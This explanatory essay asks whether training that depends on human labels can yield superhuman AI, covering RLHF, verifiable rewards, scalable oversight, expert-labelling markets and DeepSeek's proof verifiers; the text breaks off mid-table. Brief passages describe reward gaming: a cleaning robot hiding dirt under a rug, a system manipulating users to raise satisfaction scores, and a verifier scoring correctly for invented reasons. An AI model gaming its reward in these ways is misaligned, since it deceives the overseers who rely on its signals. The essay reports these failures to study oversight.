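# Can AI Training Limited by Human Supervision Produce Superhuman Systems?

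## Human supervision in AI training and the question of going beyond it

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People write example answers, grade a model's attempts, pick the better of two outputs or mark the steps of a solution, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its behaviour fits those judgements. A judgement used this way is called a *label*, and the person or model that supplies it is the *supervisor*. For a long time, supervisors found the tasks they labelled easy. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, for example, so almost anyone could label photographs for a program that could not. But developers now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks that only specialists can judge, and on some that specialists judge badly.

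A *superhuman* system is one that is better at a stated task than the best humans. Some argue that training dependent on human labels cannot produce such a system, because a model that learns from experts' labels should become about as good as the experts and then stop improving. Such training would be *supervision-limited*, meaning that the number, accuracy or reach of the available labels, rather than computing power or model size, limits its results. Whether this conclusion follows depends on where labels enter training, since they enter at several points and do not always come from people.

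### Where labels enter training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is itself the right answer. But people wrote the text, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) counts this as an implicit form of human supervision, since the model has observed human-level performance before any supervisor looks at its output. Labels that people add later may therefore teach the model less than they seem to. They may only bring out an ability it already has from pretraining, which researchers call *elicitation*.

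The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, where each label is a complete answer written by a person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from the pretrained model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and used their demonstrations in a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from better chosen text. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure treats every word of a demonstration as a perfect target, so the model also learns the demonstrator's mistakes.

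A person who writes a demonstration has to be able to do the task. Comparing answers asks less, since a reader may recognise the better of two essays without being able to write either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits the difference. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise preferences, each of which is a label. OpenAI then fitted a *reward model*, a separate network that gives a number r(x, y) to an answer y to the prompt x. For a pair in which a contractor preferred answer a to answer b, the fitting minimises

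−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The value of σ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer *a*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *a* scores one point higher, it is about 73%. In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model. A reward model thus extends a limited number of human judgements to any number of new cases, and it extends the faults in those judgements too.

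Developers can also train a reward model on another model's judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the AI company Anthropic replaced most direct human judgements of harmfulness with a model's judgements, and relied on less human input, but of higher quality. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did something similar for helpfulness. An existing DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference.

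In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, a program computes the training signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names such automatic checks as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, this way. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, and runs the model's code for a programming problem against test cases. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and an attempt with reward r receives the weight (r − mean)/(standard deviation), both computed over the 16. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, suppose four attempts are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The right attempts then receive a weight of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the right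 ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the check helps only on questions the model already sometimes gets right.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as doing without human feedback. It's true that no human grades the attempts, but someone still has to supply the problems, the stored answers and the tests.

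### Too few labels, wrong labels and no labels

Labels can be scarce because they are expensive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to reward it for something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of detailed inspection. A user could report that, but not for every training example, so the designers use signals that are easier to collect, such as visible dirt. A robot trained only on visible dirt earns as much reward for hiding a mess under the rug as for removing it. In principle, more time and money would fix this kind of shortage.

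More labels may not make up for wrong ones. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Disagreement about matters of taste need not involve error, but when a question has one correct answer, at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when many people label the same thing. A *systematic error*, which supervisors share or repeat, does not cancel out, and training on more labels of the same kind only reinforces it. Huang and colleagues expect label quality to fall as models improve, because experts will no longer find the flaws in a response or reliably tell which of two responses is better.

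For some tasks, no label is available. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal. An algorithm can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can say what an image shows, but other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or designing a transit system. One person can neither perform these tasks nor take in enough to judge someone else's attempt. Real-world outcomes, such as economic growth over several years, eventually show how good an attempt was, but they come far too slowly to train on. Tasks that cross several specialties pose a milder version of the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* starts from the observation that even the best experts know only one narrow area. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out a wrong option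 without knowing the right one, which provides a kind of weak label.

The three problems overlap. When a true label is missing, developers usually substitute something they can measure, which introduces error. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system optimises it hard. At that point, manipulating users may raise reported satisfaction more than helping them does.

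### Two meanings of "beyond"

Outperforming a supervisor is different from outperforming every human, but claims about "surpassing supervision" often conflate the two. Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones outperformed those supervisors, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. However, the supervisors were small models that fell well short of human experts. During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its final score was well above that of the average human competitor, but this alone does not make the result superhuman.

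The two meanings coincide only if the supervisor is already the best human at the task, which is the case the argument for a ceiling concerns. Results with weaker supervisors offer evidence about that case by analogy. If a small model can train a larger one to outperform it, perhaps the best experts can train a model that outperforms them. Burns and colleagues concede that the analogy has a weakness, because pretraining text contains a great deal of human-level work for a model to draw on but may contain no direct examples of superhuman work.

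Interest in the question grew out of research on AI safety. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed "scalable supervision", also called "scalable oversight", among their concrete problems, and suggested that a system might see its true reward only occasionally and learn which easily obtained signals predict it the rest of the time. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed a method called iterated amplification for tasks that nobody can judge. An expert splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the expert combines the answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. The method worked on five toy problems, using tens of thousands of examples of splitting where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled answers. However, a hand-written program played the expert, so the test did not show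 whether people can split up real problems. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested people in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using a design called sandwiching. Lay people try to get good answers, without expert help, from a model that is more capable than they are at a task but less capable than experts. On exam questions and timed reading tests, participants using a chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only five participants, and the analysis excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. A year later Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model, which made such experiments easier to repeat.

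### The argument for a ceiling

Leike (2024) raised a practical worry about human supervision in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI. Researchers check labels by paying someone more expert for better ones, but at some point there will be nobody more expert to pay.

1. Training a model on a task needs labels from people who can judge the task.
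2. Such people grow scarce as tasks get harder.
3. Nothing else can stand in for them.
4. So training stalls near the level of the best experts.

Hardly anyone disputes the core of Premise 1, that training a system on a task requires being able to evaluate how well it is doing. Christiano and colleagues state this at the outset of their paper. But this requirement doesn't specify that the evaluator must be human or competent. A supervisor who is often wrong might be enough if the errors cancel out, or if the model already has the ability and training only needs to elicit it. The sections on imperfect labels, on weak models as supervisors, and on training with few, noisy or easy labels examine this premise.

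Premise 2 is a claim about supply, and the sections on the demand for expert labels and on advanced mathematics test it. One anecdote supports the premise. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's models said that he used to find three or four tasks a week that o3 could not do, but only one or two for its successor, GPT-5. However, finding a task that a model can't do is a different skill from judging its answers.

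Premise 3 is the most open to challenge of the three, and the section on automatic checkers and assisted judges tests it. Christiano and colleagues noted that games were an exception, and verifiable rewards have since extended the exception to much of mathematics and programming. Forecasting may be another, though *Safetywashing* (2024) lists among dubious intuitive arguments the idea that forecasting systems can become superhuman because human-level supervision does not limit them. The DeepSeek developers write that a model that copies human reasoning is "inherently capped" by its examples, and they trained R1-Zero without any such examples to avoid that limit.

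The section on mathematical limits examines whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) gives a formal version of the argument in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. He measures a model's error against the truth separately from its error against human labels. He then assumes that everything the model learns about the truth passes through human signals, in which he includes curated text, and that the models that fit those signals best all have a true error at least some amount γ > 0 above the lowest achievable. It follows that no amount of data or computing power can bring the shortfall below γ. The proof is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which fails in the simplest case of random error. If labellers make mistakes independently and are right more often than wrong, the model that fits their labels best is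 the correct one. Even when the assumption holds, a model can fall short of perfection and still beat every human. His experiments with human preference data add little, because the reward models correctly predicted which of two answers people had preferred only 40% to 47% of the time, with or without an extra non-human signal, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Someone who largely accepts these premises can still draw a milder conclusion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling" on training data. Below it, developers extract good data from experts and from things that experts have made. Above it, AI systems must construct data better than any that exists, for instance by thinking for a long time about each example. Forethought expects crossing the ceiling to slow progress once but not stop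 it, arguing that it is easier to set hard problems and verify the answers than to solve them. That seems right for a programming task with good tests, but it is much less clear for the fuzzy questions Leike is concerned with, such as whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed somebody. Forethought also says that training data in many areas has already come close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

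## Why the supply of expert labels falls behind demand

Premise 2 of the argument for a ceiling holds that people who can judge a task grow scarce as the task gets harder. Scarcity alone would not hold training back, because fifty judges are plenty for a developer who needs fifty labels. The premise matters only if the hours that experts will sell fall short of the hours that developers need:

supply = N × h

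demand = L × t

Suppose N people can judge a task and each will sell h hours of work a year. A developer wants L labels a year, and each label takes t hours. In the simplest case, supervision limits training when L × t exceeds N × h.

Harder tasks reduce N almost by definition. They also raise t, partly because difficult work takes longer to check. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists' labels and notes that some of the tasks take several hours. As models improve, experts also spend longer looking for a task worth labelling. The linguist who spoke to The Information took about twice as long to find each such task with GPT-5 as with o3, if his hours stayed the same. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to label data for AI laboratories. In an October 2025 interview (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI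 and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler), he guessed that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week of probing to find one mistake in a model's legal answers. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, thought that point was six months away.

A single label can also take several people's time. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who trains models through Mercor in the evenings. Her team of 40 writes social work tasks based on fictional cases, another team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. She thinks hundreds of people work on the project.

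L depends on the training method and doesn't fall as tasks get harder. As one example of its size, Zhu and Kang report in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the developers of the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples in its reinforcement learning. The section on training with few, noisy or easy labels discusses whether far fewer would be enough.

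### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a field has a million trained people whose ability follows a bell curve, and each will sell 200 hours a year. A developer wants 100,000 labels that take ten hours each, or a million hours in total.

| Ability needed to judge the task | People who have it | Hours they supply | Demand divided by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 22,750 | 4,550,000 | 0.2 |
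| 3 standard deviations above the mean | 1,350 | 270,000 | 3.7 |
| 4 standard deviations above the mean | 32 | 6,400 | 156 |

At two standard deviations, the experts have more hours than the developer needs. At three, they can supply about a quarter of the labels needed, and at four, only 640 labels a year. Going from two to three standard deviations cuts the number of judges by a factor of 17, and going from three to four cuts it by a further factor of 42. The example also overstates supply, since it keeps t at ten hours even as difficulty rises.

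Ability may well not follow a bell curve. If it instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same average and spread, which has a fatter tail, about 7,200 people are three standard deviations above the mean, and their 1.4 million hours are more than enough. But only about 1,750 people are four standard deviations above the mean, and demand is again nearly three times supply. A fatter tail thus postpones the shortage by about one step of difficulty. A thinner tail would make the shortage start earlier, and if ability had a hard maximum, the number of judges would drop to zero at some point instead of gradually shrinking.

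Expertise is also divided by specialty. If the 1,350 people divide evenly into 30 specialties and none can judge work outside their own, each specialty has 45 judges. Some fields have very few judges for reasons unrelated to talent. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes how researchers can now scale up models for languages with little digital text faster than they can find people with the linguistic and cultural knowledge to evaluate them. A major benchmark covers 64 of 2,144 African languages, and in earlier projects a single person sometimes did all the annotation for a language. These models are nowhere near superhuman, so supervision can run short long before a model catches up with its supervisors.

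The supply of expert labels keeps up with demand only if N holds steady as tasks get harder, or if developers cut L or t as quickly as N falls.

### The market in 2026

AI laboratories buy most expert labels through intermediaries. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites a PitchBook estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. Its largest firms include Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Forbes BiH's *Genije iz sjene*. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

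Pay for AI training work varies enormously. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, lists the rates Mercor advertises and the company's compilation of pay across the industry. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports pay of $1,000 an hour at the top end.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
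| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Poets (2025) | $150 | Conversations with Tyler |
| Oncologists | up to $500 | Unell and colleagues |
| Highest-paid contractors | $1,000 | Advisor Perspectives |

Most of these figures are offers, and workers don't always get what they are offered. Dagens PS also mentions an advertisement offering €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. Still, the gap between $31 for the average trainer and several hundred dollars for an oncologist is what one would expect if qualified people become scarcer as the work gets harder. The gap also has other causes, since an oncologist's time is expensive for any employer.

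In August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, this is about 36,000 hours of work a day, or roughly 400 hours a year per contractor, twice what the worked example assumes. At that rate, the 1,350 experts would supply 540,000 hours, still only about half of the million. The size of the networks is harder to establish. Foody told the American business magazine Fast Company that Mercor had more than 100,000 experts in its network. But Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a post announcing Mercor's $20 billion valuation, claims more than five million experts "getting paid". If $4 million a day were split among five million people, each would get less than a dollar a day. The larger number may include everyone who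 has ever signed up, since Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of its talent pool, and 2% of five million is 100,000. None of these counts measures N at the frontier, which is the number of people who can still find fault with the best models.

Laboratories' budgets are mostly not public, so the best available guide to their spending on labels is the revenue of the companies that supply them. Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion in June 2026, at least twice what it had been four months earlier. For 2024, Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of the main labelling companies and found it about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. This comparison overstates the relative cost of labels, because the revenue covers everything the companies sold to anyone, while the computing cost covers only the final training runs of a handful of models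 and leaves out experiments, failed runs and buildings. Their case study of MiniMax-M1 assumes a price of $100 for each of the 140,000 samples, giving $14 million against $500,000 for computing, but some of those samples may have come from other models or existing datasets. It is clearer that spending on labels is growing quickly. In November 2026, Mercor was planning an office in Asia to win more business there, including from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

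Rising spending doesn't prove a shortage, though. The most direct claim of one comes from Foody, who told Fast Company that the laboratories' demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Dagens PS repeats the figure from that interview. Its closeness to the 3.7 in the worked example is a coincidence, because the example's inputs are invented. The figure deserves caution because Foody sells expert labour, and a reputation for scarcity helps him with customers and investors. It also covers only Mercor, and if a laboratory places the same request with Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each may count it as unmet demand. Foody did not say in which professions, or at what price, the demand goes unmet.

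Anecdotes suggest a surplus of workers lower down the market. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a freelance communications expert who was working on a project for a leading laboratory when its workforce tripled. Other workers then claimed new tasks within seconds, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks. People with PhDs write on Reddit that they cannot get a contract. A surplus of communications experts can coexist with a shortage of oncologists. The worked example has the same pattern, with more hours than needed at two standard deviations and too few at three.

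Seven of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), who had nothing to sell, said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly, though they regarded experts as the gold standard. For them, at least, experts existed but cost too much. A laboratory with billions of dollars can pay prices that a small research team can't.

### Higher pay and more training

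Pay affects both h and how many qualified people take part. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of training models as from 40 hours of social work. El Cronista interviewed a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about 10 more for Mercor on her days off. Foody says laboratories can afford this because a poet teaches the model something once, and the model then uses it with billions of users.

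In the worked example, higher pay could close the gap at three standard deviations if it persuaded each of the 1,350 experts to work about 740 hours a year, or 14 hours a week. Even at $500 an hour, the million hours needed would cost $500 million, a quarter of Mercor's annualised revenue. At four standard deviations, higher pay doesn't help much because there are only 32 experts. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would supply 64,000 hours, enough for 6,400 labels. Mercor wants to increase its number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude", according to Advisor Perspectives. An increase of just three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people, most of whom would have to be nearer the average.

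Even when a model is better than every candidate supervisor, pay can still buy useful labels as long as people can recognise good work they could not have produced themselves. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who trains models for Mercor, told Gold that a model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of, though she can presumably still judge many of them. Once nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one, N is zero for that task, and raising the hourly rate still yields only guesses.

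Companies routinely raise N itself by training people. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project that taught annotators to write precise descriptions of videos. Annotators earned a bonus for correct work and lost it if a reviewer had to fix their mistakes. After three good batches, about 100 videos, they could become reviewers themselves. This initial training was the project's largest single cost, more than the annotation itself. Companies can therefore pay to spread labelling skills that people can learn in about a hundred videos.

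Medical judgement takes far longer. Chiao draws on cases from decades of practice, and a laboratory that needs more people like her next year can't produce them by then. Suppose a training programme raised everybody in the worked example by half a standard deviation. About 6,200 people would then pass the original three-standard-deviation mark, and their 1.24 million hours would meet the demand. But if the next model raised the mark to four standard deviations, only about 230 people would pass, and they would supply 47,000 hours. Training people works if it keeps pace with the models, which have been improving quickly. Foody said in 2025 that the best score on Mercor's own test of professional work had risen by 25 to 30 percentage points in a year, to 64%.

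Once a model is better than every human expert, training human judges faces a further obstacle, because their teachers are also worse than the model. People might instead learn from the model, as chess players learn from chess programs. That could make the best human judges better than they are now, but it would not obviously bring them up to the model's level.

### From academics to working professionals

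Demand for labels has also moved away from academics and towards doctors, lawyers and bankers who can judge a model on the tasks of their actual jobs, according to TBPN's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). Foody complained that earlier tests measured academic skill, with PhD-level science questions and olympiad mathematics, when customers wanted a diagnosis or a legal draft. To build its own test, Mercor surveyed hundreds of professionals about how they spend their working time, then asked them to write tasks in the same proportions, along with criteria for grading the answers. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the demand in 2026 to models needing more than textbook knowledge to handle professional work.

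This shift eases the supply problem in one respect. There are many more practising lawyers than law professors, and a practising lawyer may be useful because she knows something nobody has written down, even if she isn't three standard deviations above her colleagues. Foody says the right approach to many legal questions exists only in experts' heads, and that a model will struggle with such a question unless the answer is in its pretraining text or an expert supplies it. In a November 2026 post, he counts more than 800 US occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet tested a model, and adds that every company also has its own systems, policies and standards. This creates a lot of work for professionals of ordinary ability. Foody concludes that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, a claim that serves his company's commercial interests.

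Demand for expert labels has moved to tasks where models are still behind experts. Labels that teach a model how accountants at a particular firm close the books bring it up to the level of those accountants, but they are little evidence of whether anybody can supervise a model that is already better than all accountants. People could still give such a model labels about what a client wants or what a company's policies are, because somebody has to supply that information however skilled the model is. Those labels would specify what the model should aim for, but its skill would have to come from somewhere else.

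### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Foody describes a rubric for poetry that rewards a poem for evoking a particular idea and having a certain style, and penalises it for saying certain things. Mercor's experts write their rubrics after consulting others in their field, according to Gold. Sometimes people apply the rubrics too. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) describes human evaluators using detailed rubrics to grade each of a model's outputs. But if a model can do the grading, one rubric can score any number of attempts without using any more of the expert's time, and the model being trained can learn from each score. This is why Foody calls the means of measuring success the most valuable kind of data, ahead of texts for a model to read.

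Suppose an expert spends ten hours on one task and its rubric, and the model makes 16 attempts at the task on each of ten passes through the training set. The rubric then yields 160 grades, at under four minutes of expert time each. If the 100,000 labels in the worked example are such grades, the developer needs only 625 rubrics, which take 6,250 hours. The 32 people four standard deviations above the mean could just about write them all. But if the labels have to cover 100,000 different tasks, each with its own rubric, the shortage is as bad as before. The 140,000 samples for MiniMax-M1 suggest that developers want variety, because a model learns a limited amount from repeated attempts at one problem. How far rubrics relieve the shortage therefore depends mostly on how many distinct tasks a model must practise before it generalises.

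Other methods direct expert time to the cases that need it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models revised a codebook, the written instructions for a labelling job, using a small amount of expert feedback on difficult cases. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had developed by hand. Unell and colleagues developed a method that needs 32.5% fewer human labels to check whether a model that grades text agrees with human graders. Several models score every text, then the method draws 20 random subsets and sends experts the one on which the models' agreement is closest to their agreement over the whole collection. The method doesn't produce training labels, but even if a similar reduction were possible for them, the million hours would fall to 675,000, still two and a half times what the 1,350 experts supply.

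A rubric contains only what its writers thought of beforehand, whereas an expert reading an answer can notice a merit she did not expect, as Chiao does when a model comes up with something she hadn't thought of. If a model finds a better treatment that the rubric doesn't mention, its answer gets no credit for it and may lose points for leaving out the standard one. Training on that rubric would then push the model back towards the rubric writers' own practice. This seldom matters when the model is worse than the experts, but it could matter a great deal when the model is better than all of them.

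Cowen raised a related objection with Foody, citing Kant's view that a rubric cannot capture taste. Foody proposed falling back on RLHF, with people of taste choosing between responses. An expert who reads the responses herself can reward a merit that no rubric anticipated, but she must spend time on every pair and be able to recognize that merit.

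## Expert labels in advanced mathematics

People who expect human supervision to hold models back often point to mathematics. Taste seldom matters there, so a wrong label is an error and not a difference of opinion, and the number of people who can follow an argument shrinks quickly as the subject gets more advanced. Labels also vary widely in price. Final answers are the cheapest, followed by marks on each step of a solution, grades for whole proofs, and new problems with verified solutions.

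### Final answers and marked steps

Anyone who has solved a problem, or found its solution in a book, can supply the final answer. A program can then grade every attempt a model makes against that one stored answer, as in the training of R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this label. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or by two errors that cancel, and still receive the full reward. Many mathematical tasks also ask for a proof, so the program has no final answer to check. The paper reports that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even when the flaws were obvious.

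Labelling each step of a solution addresses faulty reasoning directly. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. A reward model trained on these labels picked out a correct solution for about 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Because the problems were at high-school competition level, labellers needed a good mathematical education but did not have to be professors.

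The more recent *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, who trains language models, describes the work of a school friend, R, who began labelling for the platform Outlier halfway through a degree in mathematics and philosophy. R proposed a question with a single final answer. The model received both and tried to reconstruct the reasoning. R marked the first wrong line and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there until its next mistake. It typically needed up to three or four corrections to reach the end.

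Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question and answer, so every accepted question took the time of at least two people. Half of the tasks R received were these reviews. Outlier paid nothing if the model solved a question quickly, and R could spend an hour on questions that all turned out to be too easy. This is one friend's secondhand account, but it suggests that an undergraduate could still correct the model's steps, and that the slow part was finding a problem on which the model would make a mistake.

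### Grades for whole proofs

Someone who grades a proof has to follow every step and notice what is missing. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems research problems and grade the full proofs. The graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. A batch contains only ten problems. Ordinary peer review of a proof takes half a year or more, though much of that time is presumably spent waiting.

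Even in advanced mathematics, grading involves some judgement. The First Proof graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and some answers were borderline. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences published the reviewers' individual grades. Some proofs that passed as correct struck readers as strange or clunky.

Shao and colleagues tried to get more use out of a limited set of expert grades. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the experts scored.

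DeepSeek used the scores to train a *verifier*, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a *meta-verifier* on those scores to judge whether the alleged faults exist and justify the proof's score. After DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the criticisms, as judged by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

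The verifier then took over the experts' role in training a proof-writing model. For each problem this model writes a proof and an assessment of its own proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The verifier scores the proof. The self-assessment counts as accurate if it predicts that score and the meta-verifier finds its criticisms genuine. A model that writes a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 if it assesses the proof accurately, but it earns nothing if it rates the proof as rigorous.

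As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and the experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek first tried to speed up the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses, then automated the grading. The verifier analyses each proof many times, the meta-verifier votes on every alleged fault, and the proof receives the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support. A proof in which no analysis finds a genuine fault gets 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or passes them to the experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading altogether. DeepSeek reports that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement, but gives no figure.

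Repetition can help a weak grader catch many more flaws. Suppose a single analysis detects a particular flaw only 10% of the time. If the analyses are independent, at least one of 64 will detect it 99.9% of the time. But repetition also increases false alarms. If each analysis reports a nonexistent fault in a correct proof 5% of the time, 96% of correct proofs will be flagged at least once. The meta-verifier has to reject these false alarms, so the method works only if judging an alleged fault is easier than finding a real one. Repetition also doesn't help with flaws that the verifier can't detect at all.

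In its most demanding tests, DeepSeek generated 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six, plus part of another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the verifier.

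The model did better on that Putnam exam than the best human contestants, though they had only six hours and no comparable computing power. The experts who supervised the model could still read its proofs and find faults in them. The result is good evidence that human grades of ordinary proofs can train a model to write much better ones, but weaker evidence about proofs that no expert can grade.

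### New problems with verified solutions

The most expensive label is an original problem with an answer that its author is sure of. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, contains several hundred such problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days. Writing a problem takes at least as much knowledge as solving it, as well as care to ensure that it has only one interpretation.

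Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives an insider's account of the work. In May 2025 Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write problems for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Each problem was meant to be one that a professional might give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. However abstract the question, its answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more, though Epoch AI's own rules are a little looser and allow some other mathematical objects. With this restriction nobody has to check proofs, and a 20-digit number is practically impossible to guess. One public example, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of some seventy digits, and most mathematicians outside his field could not understand the question. The mathematicians thus spent days of scarce expertise on each label so that a program could check answers against it automatically.

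These labels quickly become obsolete. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for the labelling company Surge AI. According to Dagens PS, he constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour. The article doesn't give a source for the story or report how often this happens. Still, an expert who tests models for a living badly misjudged what they could solve, and he loses a problem each time he does so.

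### From school arithmetic to FrontierMath

As models have improved, benchmarks have needed labels from people with more expertise. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic, against 60% for a group of children aged nine to twelve. Any good teacher could have written those questions, and by 2023 the test was easy for the company's best model. On the hardest questions in a set of high-school competition problems, which a former competitor could have written, OpenAI's models went from 23% in mid-2023 to 95% at the end of 2024.

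FrontierMath appeared in late 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of it. It originally had three tiers, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level, and Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025. It isn't always clear which tiers a published score covers.

| When | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
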